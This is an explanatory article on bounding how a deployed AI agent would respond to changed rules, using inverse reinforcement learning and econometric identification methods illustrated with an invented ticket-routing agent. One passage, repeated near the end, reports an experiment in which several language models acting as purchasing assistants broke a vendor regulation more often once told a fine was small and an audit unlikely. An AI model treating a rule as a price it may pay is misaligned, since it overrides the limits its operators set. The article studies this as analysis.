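# Bounding how a deployed AI agent would respond to changed rules when its reward function cannot be recovered from logs

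## What logs show and what a rule change asks

An AI agent is a program, today usually built around a large language model, that carries out a task by taking a series of actions, such as calling a tool or approving a request. Organisations that run such agents often want to know how one would behave under different rules. Here, a rule change means any change to an agent's payoffs, available actions or information, or to the consequences of its actions. The easiest evidence to obtain is the record of what the agent has already done. Economists have long had the same problem with firms and households, and machine-learning researchers later met it in inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), the field that infers an agent's goals from its behaviour. In both fields, several different goals often fit the record equally well but can lead to different predictions about what the agent would do next.

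Wang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents*, reviewed 90 studies of how developers produce and analyse agent logs. Depending on the software, a log may record each operation's inputs, results, time and cost, the permissions in force, and any plan or rationale the agent wrote out. A written rationale comes closest to stating the agent's goal, but it is also the agent's output, and it may not mention rules that do not exist yet. Wang and colleagues conclude that even detailed logs may not be enough to support the claims analysts base on them.

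### The ticket agent

In an invented example, an agent handles customer-support tickets. It sends each ticket down a fast path, which closes it the same day, or down a review path, where a person checks the answer first. In the logs, 73% of tickets went down the fast path. The operator is considering a rule change and wants to know how it would affect that percentage.

*Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) formally defines the reinforcement learning terms usually used for such problems. A state is the situation in which the agent chooses, including the ticket's text, the customer and the length of the queue. To simplify the arithmetic, suppose that all tickets are alike and that routing one has no effect on the next. The actions are the two paths. A policy gives the probability of each action in each state, so the ticket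 agent's policy is 73% fast and 27% review. A reward function, which economists call a payoff or utility function, assigns a number to each step, and the analyst models the agent as pursuing the long-run sum of those numbers. The numbers are part of the analyst's model and need not appear in the agent's code.

Getting from rewards to actions takes a further assumption, the behavioural model. The simplest one is exact optimisation, where the agent always takes an action with the highest value. It fits the ticket agent badly: an exact optimiser would split identical tickets 73 to 27 only if the two paths were worth precisely the same, and then nothing in the model would explain why the split is 73 to 27 and not 50 to 50. Much IRL research therefore uses logit choice, also called Boltzmann rationality, which makes better actions more likely without making them certain:

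$$P(a \mid s) = \frac{e^{\beta Q(s,a)}}{\sum_{a'} e^{\beta Q(s,a')}}$$

Here $Q(s,a)$ is the value of taking action $a$ in state $s$: the immediate reward plus whatever the agent can expect later if it acts optimally from then on. The number $\beta$ sets how sharply choices respond to value. With two actions the formula reduces to

$$\ln\frac{P(\text{fast})}{P(\text{review})} = \beta\,[Q(\text{fast}) - Q(\text{review})].$$

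The left-hand side is the log odds of the fast path. Economists rely on the same relation. Under logit, differences in log choice probabilities equal differences in value, as Kalouptsidi, Scott and Souza-Rodrigues (2021) note in *Identification of counterfactuals in dynamic discrete choice models*. For the ticket agent, the odds are 0.73/0.27, or about 2.7, and their natural logarithm is about 1. Setting $\beta$ to 1 only fixes the unit of measurement. From the whole log, we then learn only that the fast path is worth one unit more to the agent than the review path.

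### Four kinds of rule change

Kalouptsidi and colleagues also list the kinds of changes that economists simulate with such models. One kind gives one group of agents the payoffs of another. For an AI system, this resembles replacing the agent, so it is outside the present question. Four other kinds do apply to AI systems.

**A stated penalty** lowers the payoff of one action by a known amount. If the operator charges the ticket agent half a unit for each use of the fast path, the log odds fall from 1 to 0.5 and the fast path's share falls to 62%. The calculation requires only the difference in value between the actions, which the analyst can get from the logs. It also assumes that the analyst can convert a fine in dollars into the formula's units, and that announcing the fine affects the agent only by lowering that payoff.

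That last assumption can fail badly. In *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?*, Okamoto, Erol and Erol (2026) had twelve language models act as a purchasing assistant under a regulation that required certified vendors. The cheapest certified vendor charged $5,200 and the cheapest uncertified one $2,800. With no fine mentioned, Gemini 3 Flash chose a certified vendor every time. When the prompt added that an audit was unlikely and the fine was $2,400, the model did so in 34% of trials. Compliance fell in seven of the models and stayed at 100% in the other five. A fine can only make a violation less profitable, so the payoff change alone should not reduce compliance. The added sentence must have altered something besides the payoff. Okamoto and colleagues suggest that it led the models to treat the fine as the price of a violation rather than treat the violation as prohibited, as happened with parents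 when a day-care centre began fining them for late pickups and late pickups rose.

**A proportional change** multiplies a payoff, as when a government subsidises a percentage of firms' costs of entering a market. Doubling both of the ticket agent's payoffs doubles the gap between them and raises the fast share to 88%. An exact optimiser would not react, because the better path stays better, so the prediction depends on the behavioural model. Halving only the fast path's payoff is harder to predict, because the payoff is unknown and so is the size of the cut. The evidence on scaling all payoffs together comes from older models and is mixed. *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory* (2025) scaled the payoffs of a prisoner's dilemma up and down. GPT-4o played more selfishly as the stakes shrank, Mistral Large defected more as they grew, and Claude 3.5 Haiku showed no consistent pattern.

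**A change in what actions lead to** leaves the payoffs unchanged. Suppose the team behind the fast path shrinks and its tickets now take three days to close. The effect depends on how much the agent favored the path for its same-day closing, and on whether it finds out about the delay. Ye (2026), in *Set-shifting Behavioral Test for Harnessed Agents*, gave models three groups of interchangeable tools and changed, without notice, which group worked. After a switch to a group that had never worked earlier in the session, GPT-5.5 completed the task in 87% of turns, largely by calling several groups at once. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite completed it in 39%, and in more than half of its turns it did not call the working group. This gap would have been hard to predict from logs recorded before the switch.

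**A new or removed action** changes the options available to the agent. If the operator withdraws permission to use the fast path, every ticket goes to review, and predicting this takes no model. If the operator adds a third path, such as escalation to an engineer, the logs contain no choice that reveals its value. A new option can also change the value of the old ones. *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026) compares people and language models in a game where players put tokens into a common pot, with and without the ability to punish one another. When punishment was available, people's contributions in the final round rose by about twelve tokens, while the models' contributions fell by between 0.25 and 2.32 tokens, depending on model size.

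### Why logged frequencies need not carry over

The simplest forecast for the ticket agent is that it will keep choosing the fast path 73% of the time. A standard objection from economics is Robert Lucas's 1976 argument, as summarised in *Economic World Model* (2026), that a change of policy alters people's expectations and their best decisions, so equations fitted to behaviour under one policy may not hold under the next. *Robust Multi-agent Counterfactual Prediction* (Peysakhovich, Kroer and Lerer, 2019) uses auctions as an example. In a first-price auction, the winner pays its own bid, so bidders have a reason to bid less than the item is worth to them. A second-price auction removes that reason because the winner pays the runner-up's bid. An analyst who used first-price bids to predict second-price revenue would get it wrong, even with a perfect record of every bid.

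The logged 73% has the same defect, since it reflects both whatever the agent pursues and the rules it was under at the time. *DSGE as a Structured World Model* (2026), named after a family of macroeconomic models, states the point as a proposition. A model that has learned the fixed parts of a system separately from the policy rule can still predict correctly when a new rule is substituted, while a model fitted to the combination will be off by the difference between what the system does under the new rule and what it did under the old one. If the agents look ahead, the substitution also requires working out how they will decide under the new rule.

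Logged frequencies sometimes hold after a rule change. *Evidence-Based Policy Choice in Macroeconomics* (2026) cites an argument by the economists Eric Leeper and Tao Zha that some policy changes are so modest that the public would take a long time to notice them, and that the old estimates still work in the meantime. Whether an AI agent notices a change depends partly on whether the change reaches its inputs. A penalty recorded only in the finance department's spreadsheet leaves the ticket agent at 73%, however large the penalty is. A single sentence in the prompt moved Gemini 3 Flash by 66 percentage points. The monetary size of a rule change is therefore a poor guide to whether the logged frequency will hold.

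### What more data can settle

A forecast for the ticket agent has two kinds of uncertainty. One comes from the finite number of tickets. If the tickets are independent, the standard error of the 73% is 1.4 percentage points with a log of 1,000 tickets and 0.14 with a log of 100,000.

The other kind stays the same size. In the plan to halve the fast path's payoff, suppose the fast path was worth 1 and review 0 under the old rules. Halving the payoff leaves a gap of 0.5, and the agent chooses the fast path 62% of the time. If the two were instead worth 3 and 2 under the old rules, the logs from that period would look the same however many tickets they covered, because the agent's choices depend only on the difference. But halving would then leave the fast path worth 1.5 against 2 for review, and its share would drop to 38%.

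Manski (1992), in *Identification Problems in the Social Sciences*, calls the first kind a statistical problem and the second an identification problem, and holds that the second is the core difficulty of social science. Larger samples sharpen the inferences a researcher can already make, but new kinds of inference need new knowledge or a new kind of data. Manski also warns that a poor fit can reveal a wrong model only where there are observations. Beyond them, the model's failure is undetectable, and models that fit the data equally well can keep giving different predictions indefinitely. Every ticket in the log was routed under the old rules, so a good fit to the log is no evidence that a behavioural model will predict correctly under the new ones.

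A quantity is point-identified if unlimited data of the available type, together with the stated assumptions, would determine its value uniquely. This is essentially Lewbel's (2018) definition in *The Identification Zoo*. If more than one value remains possible, those values form the identified set. Molinari (2020), in *Microeconometrics with Partial Identification*, calls this set the sharp identification region and distinguishes it from an outer region, which contains every value in the set and possibly some that the data and assumptions rule out. Sharp bounds are the ends of the narrowest interval that the data and assumptions justify.

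In the halving example, with no assumption about what review is worth, the new fast share could lie anywhere between 0 and 100%. If the analyst can defend the assumption that review is worth between 0 and 2 units, the sharp bounds are 38% and 62%. An interval from 30% to 70% would also be correct, but wider than necessary. If the analyst assumes review is worth exactly 0, the share is point-identified at 62%, but this forecast is only as good as the assumption. Ho and Rosen (2015), in *Partial Identification in Applied Research*, describe this as a trade of credibility for precision, which analysts can examine by reporting the answer under several sets of assumptions.

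Whether the logs identify an answer also depends on the question. Under logit, they determine that the ticket agent's response to a half-unit penalty is 62%, even though they don't determine its reward function. Kalouptsidi and colleagues prove more generally that some predictions about new rules can be identified even when the model is not, including the responses to a penalty of known size and to the loss of an action. Responses to most other payoff changes are identified only under restrictive conditions. Skalse and Abate reach a compatible result in IRL. For the standard behavioural models, ambiguity in the reward is harmless when the inferred reward is used in the environment it was inferred from, but there is no such guarantee in a new environment.

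Researchers have taken four positions on this problem. Economists have traditionally added enough assumptions to recover a single reward function, then re-solved the agent's problem under the new rules. In *Counterfactual Analysis for Structural Dynamic Discrete Choice Models*, Kalouptsidi, Kitamura and colleagues instead compute the range of outcomes across every reward function that fits the choices and some milder restrictions. Peysakhovich and colleagues start from a standard model, let the agents fall short of optimal play by up to a stated amount, and report the best and worst outcomes possible within that limit. The most pessimistic position is that behaviour alone cannot support the prediction when both the agent's reward and its departures from rationality are unknown. This position draws on impossibility theorems that Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann published in 2018.

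## The case for recovering the reward first

Economists who recover the reward first do so because they expect it to stay the same when the rules change. An agent may want the same things under new rules, even though its behaviour should change.

### Lucas's argument

*Econometric Policy Evaluation* (Lucas, 1976) directed the argument at the large statistical models that economists then used to compare government policies. These models had equations for consumption, investment, wages and prices, with coefficients fitted to past data. Lucas accepted that they forecast the near future well, partly because forecasters kept adjusting them. But the coefficients reflected what people expected of the old policy, so accurate short-term forecasts were no evidence that a model could predict the effect of a new policy.

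In one of Lucas's examples, each producer sees the price of its own goods but has to guess the general price level, and it produces more when its own price looks relatively high. While average inflation is steady, higher inflation consistently goes with higher output in the data. A government relying on that relation might raise inflation permanently to get more output. Once producers came to expect the higher rate, it would no longer mislead them, and output would return to its normal path. The fitted relation would fail even though the producers' technology and tastes had not changed.

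Lucas saw some hope of forecasting people's response to a policy change only if the government announces it as a rule they understand. If policy changes through a series of unexplained decisions, people work out the new pattern slowly and nobody can forecast their response. Policy makers who want to predict how citizens will respond therefore "must take the latter into their confidence". For the ticket agent, that means telling it about the new rule, so that the agent and the analyst work from the same description.

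*Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, 2021) cites Lucas's critique as a reason for IRL to look for the agent's actual reward rather than just any reward that reproduces its current behaviour.

*DSGE as a Structured World Model* applies the same critique to neural networks that learn to predict how an environment moves from one state to the next. In simulated economies, such networks made typical errors of 0.004 to 0.08 standard deviations under conditions like those in their training data, but the errors of the most flexible networks reached 3 to 4 standard deviations under extreme shocks. In the economies where a new policy rule led to unfamiliar states, adding training data generated by an economic model under other rules cut the error under those rules by a factor of 10 to 280. The same economic model generated the test data, so the experiment shows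 how much a correct structure helps but not how an analyst would know that a structure is correct.

### From logged choices to a reward

Economists and machine-learning researchers developed the same model of a forward-looking agent from different assumptions. In the economists' version, dynamic discrete choice, each action brings a reward plus a random bonus that only the agent sees. The agent takes the action with the highest total, so its choices look random only to the analyst. In the machine-learning version, entropy-regularised IRL, the agent randomises on purpose because it earns a bonus for spreading out its choices. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL* (Kang, 2026) proves that the two versions produce the same logit probabilities and the same logs when the random bonuses follow a Gumbel distribution and the scales match. An analyst can therefore use results from either field.

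With the unit of reward chosen so that the logit formula's $\beta$ is 1, both versions rest on two equations:

$$Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + \gamma\,E[V(s') \mid s,a], \qquad V(s) = \ln \sum_{a} e^{Q(s,a)}.$$

The left equation is the Bellman equation. It says that the value of an action, $Q(s,a)$, is its immediate reward $r(s,a)$ plus $\gamma$ times the expected value of the next state $s'$. The discount factor $\gamma$ is between 0 and 1 and sets how much the agent cares about the future. The right equation defines $V(s)$, the value of being in a state before choosing an action, as a smoothed version of the highest $Q$ in that state.

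To recover the reward, the analyst first counts how often the agent took each action in each state, which gives an estimate of its policy $\pi(a \mid s)$, and how often each next state followed, which gives the transition probabilities. The analyst then takes logarithms to convert the choice probabilities into value differences, a step known as Hotz–Miller inversion after the economists Joseph Hotz and Robert Miller. For the ticket agent, this step gave the fast path a value one unit higher than review.

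The last step separates the immediate reward from the value of what comes later. Logit choice implies that $\ln \pi(a \mid s) = Q(s,a) - V(s)$. Substituting the Bellman equation and rearranging gives

$$r(s,a) = \ln \pi(a \mid s) + V(s) - \gamma\,E[V(s') \mid s,a].$$

If the analyst knows $\gamma$, the only unknown on the right is $V$. Economists usually find it by assuming that they already know the reward of one action in every state, called the anchor action. In John Rust's 1987 model of when to replace bus engines, the anchor is replacement, and its cost is part of the model's specification. If the anchor action $a_0$ has a reward of zero, the formula becomes

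$$V(s) = -\ln \pi(a_0 \mid s) + \gamma\,E[V(s') \mid s,a_0].$$

This has exactly one solution when $\gamma$ is below 1, and that solution determines the rewards of all the other actions. To forecast behaviour under new rules, the analyst keeps $r$, updates whatever those rules alter, and solves the original pair of equations again.

### Many rewards for one policy

Without the anchor, the log does not determine $V$. Cao and colleagues prove that any function of the state can stand in for $V$ in the formula for $r$, and that each choice yields exactly one reward that reproduces the logged policy. Any two of these rewards differ by a term of the form

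$$c(s) - \gamma\,E[c(s') \mid s,a],$$

where $c$ is the difference between the two versions of $V$.

Adding this term to any reward does not change behaviour. Suppose the addition raises the value of every action in each state $s$ by $c(s)$. The value of the state, $V(s)$, then also rises by $c(s)$, because adding the same amount to every exponent multiplies the sum by $e^{c(s)}$. The discounted future value of an action therefore rises by $\gamma\,E[c(s') \mid s,a]$, which cancels the part that the term subtracts. This leaves a rise of $c(s)$ for every action, as supposed. Logit probabilities depend only on differences in value between actions in the same state, so the policy does not change.

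The ambiguity is large. With 1,000 states and two actions, a reward function contains 2,000 numbers. The policy contains only 1,000 independent numbers, because the two action probabilities in each state add up to 1. That leaves one free number, $c(s)$, for every state.

Several researchers reached versions of this result. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, described all the rewards under which a given policy is optimal for an exact optimiser. That set includes a reward of zero everywhere, which is even less informative because it makes every policy optimal. Magnac and Thesmar (2002), in *Identifying Dynamic Discrete Decision Processes*, studied what choices can reveal in the economists' model. Kang credits Magnac and Thesmar with proving that rewards with the same choice probabilities differ only by a term like the one above, and credits Cao and colleagues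 with proving the corresponding result for entropy-regularised IRL.

### Two rewards for the ticket agent

The ambiguity affects forecasts when a rule change alters the outcomes of actions. Suppose the agent sends a new ticket to either a fast path or review, and the ticket then ends up "closed same day" or "closed later", with no further decisions. Under the old rules, the fast path always leads to "closed same day" and review always leads to "closed later". Each ticket is finished after two steps, so $\gamma$ can be 1.

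One possible reward function, the path reward, gives the agent 1 for using the fast path and 0 for anything else. If $c$ is 1 in the state "closed same day" and 0 everywhere else, the formula subtracts 1 from the reward for the fast path, which leads to that state, and adds 1 to the reward for the state itself. The result is a second reward function, the speed reward, which gives 1 for reaching "closed same day" and nothing for the path taken. Under either reward, the fast path is worth one unit more than review, and the agent chooses it 73% of the time.

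Then the operator reorganises the two teams. Review now closes tickets the same day and the fast path does not, and the agent has this information. Under the path reward, both options keep their values, so the fast path's share stays at 73%. Under the speed reward, review is now worth one unit more than the fast path, so the fast path's share drops to 27%.

Other values of $c$ fit the log just as well:

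| Pay for using the fast path | Pay for closing the same day | Fast share before | Fast share after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (path reward) | 0 | 73% | 73% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 73% | 50% |
| 0 (speed reward) | 1 | 73% | 27% |
| −1 | 2 | 73% | 5% |

The forecasts differ because the term subtracts the expected $c$ of the next state under the old transitions. Once the transitions change, the subtraction no longer cancels the value the agent expects. For the speed reward, the swap lowers the future value of the fast path by one unit and raises that of review by one, which changes the gap from 1 to −1. By contrast, a half-unit penalty on the fast path still gives 62% in every row of the table.

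### Assumptions that select one reward

Defenders of recovery know about this ambiguity but reply that an analyst usually has further information, which they typically use by setting an anchor action. Kang calls the anchor a normalisation rather than a restriction, because a model with an anchor can still fit any logit policy. Van der Laan, Bibaut and Kallus (2026) generalise the anchor in *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models*, where the analyst may instead fix the average reward in each state under some reference policy. They suggest using domain knowledge to choose what to fix. For example, staying out of a market plausibly yields zero reward.

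A normalisation can determine the forecast even if it doesn't worsen the fit. To anchor the ticket agent's reward, the analyst sets it to 0 for review and in the two closed states, where only one thing can happen. This rules out the speed reward before any data come in. The analyst then recovers the path reward and forecasts 73% after the reorganisation.

Adversarial IRL, a common machine-learning method that Justin Fu and colleagues introduced in 2017, makes the opposite assumption, that the reward depends only on the state. It needs this assumption to separate reward from future value when it extracts a reward from a classifier trained to tell the expert's behaviour from an imitator's. For the ticket agent, the assumption rules out the path reward and leaves the speed reward, so the forecast is 27%. Kang shows that the method needs three more conditions to recover a reward: actions whose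 outcomes are certain, a well-connected set of states that the data cover, and training that reaches an exact equilibrium. Even when training succeeds, the classifier yields only $\ln \pi(a \mid s)$, which the analyst could have obtained by counting actions in the logs.

Economists have had the same problem with firms that enter and leave markets. Hao, Kasahara and Shimotsu (2026), in *Semiparametric Identification of the Discount Factor and Payoff Function*, cite earlier work showing that a firm's choices alone are not enough to separate its fixed costs, its entry costs and what it recovers on leaving. Researchers often assume that a firm recovers nothing on leaving, which can change their predictions about new policies.

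Hao, Kasahara and Shimotsu propose replacing such conventions with shape restrictions, which are qualitative assumptions that economic theory supports. For example, one might assume that a payoff rises with market profitability, or that it rises at a decreasing rate. Combined with the observed choices, these assumptions give equations and inequalities that the payoffs and the discount factor must satisfy. With enough of these constraints, both can be point-identified without fixing the payoff of any action in advance.

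Choice data alone do not identify the discount factor, as Abbring and Daljord (2020) note, so most researchers fix it, usually between 0.9 and 0.99. Hao, Kasahara and Shimotsu estimated it from the crop choices of farmers in Story County, Iowa, between 2012 and 2023. One group planted corn after corn about 40% of the time. If the farmers' payoff is assumed only to rise with market profitability, this group's discount factor lies between 0.681 and 0.848, below the usual range. A model with a conventional value would overstate these farmers' patience and could give wrong predictions for any policy whose benefits arrive late.

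The analyst might assume, as a shape restriction, that the ticket agent never prefers a ticket to close later. Then $c$ cannot be negative, and the fast path's share after the reorganisation cannot exceed 73%. But both the path reward and the speed reward satisfy this assumption, so it does not rule out either one. To get a single forecast, the analyst would need to know how much of the fast path's appeal comes from the speed of closing. Cao and colleagues instead recover the reward, up to a constant, by observing the same agent in sufficiently different environments.

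### Better estimates and reward transfer

Much recent work improves estimation after an analyst has chosen a normalisation. Older economic methods gave confidence intervals but required a simple formula for the reward. Flexible machine-learning methods don't require the formula, but they usually don't give intervals. Van der Laan and colleagues construct flexible estimators with valid confidence intervals. These can estimate, for example, how much value an agent would obtain if it lost some of its actions and chose again among the rest.

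They also show that some questions need no normalisation. An analyst can compare two policies in the original environment by using $\ln \pi(a \mid s)$ as if it were the reward. Over a whole run, the $c$ terms cancel between steps, leaving only the starting state's $c$, which is the same for both policies. The difference in value between the policies is therefore correct even if the reward is not. The cancellation again relies on the old transitions, so this shortcut does not establish how the ticket agent would respond to the reorganisation.

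In *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2026) prove that, for rewards built as weighted sums of known features, the squared error in the estimated weights shrinks in proportion to $1/n$, where $n$ is the number of logged runs. The result holds even if no reward in the chosen family explains the agent's behaviour, but the estimate then approaches the best-fitting member of the family, which may not predict behaviour well under new rules. Their measure of error also does not count differences between rewards that do not affect behaviour, such as the difference between the path reward and the speed reward.

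*Reward Transfer from Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hao, van der Laan and colleagues, 2026) addresses the use of a recovered reward in a new environment. In its example, researchers observe a driver on a closed test track and want to use the driver's reward on city streets. A two-stage method estimates the reward on the track, then treats it as known and finds the best policy for the streets, so any error from the first stage passes directly into the second. The paper's coupled method solves the equations for both environments together, as a minimax problem in which one set of functions represents candidate values and another is used to detect violations of the Bellman equations. Small errors in the values estimated for the track then have no first-order effect on the values for the streets. Tests in a simulator of sepsis treatment supported the theoretical comparison of the two methods.

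Hao and colleagues prove that the two procedures give the same answer with unlimited data. Both start from a normalised reward. If the normalisation has picked the path reward but the agent pursues the speed reward, the coupled method will give a more precise estimate of 73%, which is the wrong answer. The method also assumes that the observed behaviour follows the logit model exactly in the original environment, and it needs data on the outcomes of actions in the new one. An operator could collect these data without involving the agent, by sending a few tickets through the reorganised teams.

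### Structural estimates for language models

Researchers have begun to fit models of this kind to language models. Murthy, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Models Can Reveal Interpretable Value Trade-offs in Language Models*, used a logit model of polite speech that psychologists had developed for people. In a typical scenario, someone has baked a cake, the speaker privately rates it from one to five stars, and the language model picks one of eight descriptions for the speaker to give. The utility of a description combines how well it conveys the true rating, how good it makes the listener feel, and how it makes the speaker's balance of honesty and kindness appear. Murthy and colleagues estimated the weight of each component from the language model's choices.

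Murthy and colleagues tested Anthropic, Google and OpenAI models from 2024 and 2025, with different amounts of reasoning. The versions that reasoned before answering put more weight on conveying the truth than on the listener's feelings. Instructions to be informative or kind shifted the weights in the expected directions, and by more than the same goals had shifted people's weights. In smaller open models, the largest shifts came in the first quarter of training on human or synthetic preferences, and the choice of base model seemed to matter more than the feedback data or the training method. The fitted weights predicted held-out choices with a mean squared error of 0.03, compared with 0.06 for randomly drawn weights.

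Those held-back choices came from the same prompts and goals as the rest, so they test the fit but not predictions under new rules. The effect of the instructions is also awkward for the recovery view, which requires the reward to stay the same when the rules change. If an instruction to be kind counts as a new payoff, a changed weight is expected, but weights estimated under one system prompt may then not apply under another. This matters because operators often introduce new rules by editing the prompt.

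In *XChoice*, Qi, Huang and colleagues (2026) compared how people and five language models divide a day among work, leisure, sleep and personal care, and other activities. They gave each model the age, education, earnings and other characteristics of 4,307 respondents to the American Time Use Survey, and asked it to allocate each respondent's 1,440 minutes. They fitted the same form of utility function to the respondents' real days and to each model's answers, with the weights for "other activities" set to zero as the normalisation. Claude 3.7's weights were closest to the human ones, with an average deviation of 0.094, and Qwen 2.5's were furthest away at 0.189. Some characteristics had opposite effects in the survey and in a model's answers. For example, being Black raised the weight on leisure by 0.164 in the survey but lowered it by 0.119 in DeepSeek-V3's answers.

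Because the models were standing in for other people, these weights describe how a model represents those people's days, which may differ from what it would pursue as an agent. Qi and colleagues ran a check they base on Lucas's critique. They changed the mix of respondents slightly and measured how far the estimated weights moved, compared with the coefficients of ordinary statistical models. A test closer to Lucas's argument would keep the respondents and change the rules. For example, their utility function predicts that if the day had only 20 hours, every activity would keep its share.

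## The case for bounding the outcome directly

After the ticket agent's two teams swap speeds, one normalisation gives a forecast of 73% for the fast path and another gives 27%, and the logs fit both. Since the late 1980s, the economist Charles Manski has argued that an analyst in this position should report the range. The analyst first works out what the data imply with no assumptions about what wasn't observed, then adds assumptions one at a time and reports the interval each one justifies. Molinari explains that the goal is to show how much of the answer comes from the data and how much from the assumptions, not to reach a single number, though the process may end in one.

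In *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories Are Underdetermined*, Manski (2026) calls the trade-off between credibility and precision the Law of Decreasing Credibility. People who disagree about the strong assumptions may still accept the weak ones, and each person can use the narrowest interval whose assumptions they accept.

### What the data imply on their own

The basic calculation dates from *Nonparametric Bounds on Treatment Effects* (Manski, 1990). Suppose the operator wants to send every ticket down the fast path and asks how many customers' problems would stay solved. Suppose also that tickets differ, and that 80% of the tickets the agent sent down the fast path stayed solved. The overall share is then

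$$P(\text{solved if fast}) = 0.80 \times 0.73 + u \times 0.27,$$

where $u$ is the share of the reviewed tickets that would have stayed solved on the fast path. Nobody observed $u$, because those tickets went to review. It could be anything from 0 to 1, so the answer lies between 58% and 85%.

This interval is 27 percentage points wide because 27% of tickets have an unobserved outcome, and those tickets could all fail or all succeed. In general, if a share $p$ of cases received the treatment and a share $m$ of those succeeded, the bounds are $mp$ and $mp + (1-p)$. A longer log narrows them only if $p$ rises.

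Assumptions can narrow the bounds. If 90% of the reviewed tickets stayed solved, and the analyst assumes that review never does worse than the fast path on the same ticket, then $u$ cannot exceed 0.90 and the upper bound falls from 85% to 83%. If the analyst instead assumes that the reviewed tickets were just like the others, $u$ and the answer are both 0.80. Statisticians call this assumption "missing at random". Manski considers it rarely credible outside a randomised experiment, and it looks doubtful here because the agent may have sent the harder tickets to review.

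Combining several sources of data can also narrow the bounds. In Manski's example, the records of three clinicians put patients' survival probability at 40–70%, 20–60% and 50–100%. If the three groups of patients have the same true probability, it must lie in all three intervals, so it is between 50% and 60%. Both ends of that range come from the two wider intervals. An operator with several deployments of the same agent could combine their logs similarly, provided the tickets were comparable.

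For a rule that has not yet applied to any ticket, the unobserved share is 100% and the worst-case bounds run from 0 to 100%. Any forecast then needs an assumption that connects behaviour under the new rule to behaviour under the old one.

### Predicting choices from preference types

Manski (2007), in *Partial Identification of Counterfactual Choice Probabilities*, made such a connection without a formula for payoffs. The method assumes that every choice follows a ranking of the options without ties, and that the mix of rankings stays the same when the available options change. Each ranking is a preference type. In economics, the types usually represent different people, but Scheid, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Semiparametric inference on identification sets in choice modeling*, point out that they can also represent one decision maker's changing states, such as intent or mood. The ticket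 agent's ranking could likewise vary from ticket to ticket.

Suppose the agent has a third path, escalation to an engineer, and the logs show 50% of tickets on the fast path, 30% in review and 20% escalated. The operator plans to withdraw the fast path and wants to know how many tickets would go to review. Three options can be ranked in six ways:

| Share of tickets | Ranking, best first | Choice from all three | Choice without the fast path |
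|---|---|---|---|
| $\theta_1$ | fast, review, escalate | fast | review |
| $\theta_2$ | fast, escalate, review | fast | escalate |
| $\theta_3$ | review, fast, escalate | review | review |
| $\theta_4$ | review, escalate, fast | review | review |
| $\theta_5$ | escalate, fast, review | escalate | escalate |
| $\theta_6$ | escalate, review, fast | escalate | escalate |

The logs restrict the shares through three equations:

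$$\theta_1+\theta_2=0.5, \qquad \theta_3+\theta_4=0.3, \qquad \theta_5+\theta_6=0.2.$$

No share can be negative. Review's share under the new rule is $\theta_1+\theta_3+\theta_4$, which equals $\theta_1+0.3$. The analyst can find its lowest and highest possible values with a linear program, which minimises or maximises a sum of unknowns subject to linear equations and inequalities. With more options this takes software, but here it can be done by hand. Any value of $\theta_1$ from 0 to 0.5 is consistent with the logs, so review's share lies between 30% and 80%. The width of this range is again the unobserved share, because the second choice for the 50% of tickets that took the fast path is not in the logs.

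Two different assumptions can each fit the logs perfectly and give a single answer, yet the answers differ. Logit choice divides the displaced tickets in proportion to the existing shares. Review and escalation were chosen in the ratio 3 to 2, so review ends up with 60%. Alternatively, because the three paths involve increasing amounts of human work, the analyst might rule out any ranking that puts the middle option last. Then $\theta_2$ and $\theta_5$ are zero, all the displaced tickets go to review, and its share is 80%.

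Scheid and colleagues use a standard example to show that logit's proportional rule can give strange results. Half of a group of commuters drive and half take a blue bus. The bus company then adds a red bus, identical except for its colour. One would expect the two buses to split the existing bus passengers, but logit gives each of the three options a third, so the drivers' share falls from a half to a third. With preference types alone, the drivers' share could be anything from 0 to 50%. This interval contains the sensible answer of 50%, but it is wide because the method isn't given the information that the buses are alike.

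The method also requires the available options to be unrelated to the chooser's preferences. Wang (2026), in *Random Utility Model with Endogenously Assigned Menus*, describes a delivery platform with a sushi restaurant and a pizzeria, each preferred by half of the users. The platform adds an expensive sushi restaurant that nobody orders from, and shows it mainly to sushi lovers. The original sushi restaurant then receives 10% of the orders from lists without the expensive restaurant and 90% of the orders from lists with it. An analyst might conclude that the expensive restaurant acts as a decoy, although no user's preferences have changed. Wang proves that when the lists can depend on preferences, a population of perfectly rational users could produce any pattern of choices.

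Wang recovers useful bounds by also counting how often each list appears, which in this example is half the time. The original sushi restaurant receives 50% of all orders across both lists, and everyone who orders from it prefers it to the pizzeria. If every user saw the short list, the restaurant's share would therefore be exactly 50%. If everyone saw the long list, its share would be between 45% and 50%, since 5% of users chose it from the short list and might have preferred the newcomer. The ticket agent's logs would have the same problem if the operator had allowed escalation only for tickets that looked difficult. An analyst would then also need the tickets without that permission, and a count of the tickets with and without it.

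### Extensions of the method

In what economists call random utility models, choices follow a distribution of rankings or utilities. Sher, Fox and colleagues (2011) show in *Partial Identification of Heterogeneity in Preference Orderings Over Discrete Choices* that the shares of different preference types in these models can often only be bounded. With four or more options, the shares are not point-identified even if the analyst has seen choices from every possible subset of the options. Linear programming still gives the lowest and highest possible share for any particular preference.

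Kitamura and Stoye (2019), in *Nonparametric Counterfactuals in Random Utility Models*, extend the method to shoppers who divide a budget among goods at different prices. Shoppers can choose from infinitely many purchases, but two purchases give the same information about preferences if they fall on the same side of every budget line. Grouping them leaves a finite number of types. Kitamura and Stoye prove the resulting bounds are sharp.

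The number of types still grows quickly, and Bhattacharya (2021), in *The Empirical Content of Binary Choice Models*, considers the type-based approach impractical for data with many different prices and incomes. For decisions about whether to buy, Bhattacharya replaces it with two conditions on the share of people who buy. That share cannot rise when the price alone rises, or when price and income rise by the same amount. Together with some technical conditions, these are equivalent to every person maximising some utility function.

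Such conditions let an operator bound the outcome by comparing logs. If an operator has logs from periods with no penalty and with a penalty of one unit, the fast path's share under a half-unit penalty should lie between the two logged shares. AI agents may not satisfy even this condition, since several models in Okamoto and colleagues' experiment complied less when the prompt mentioned a fine.

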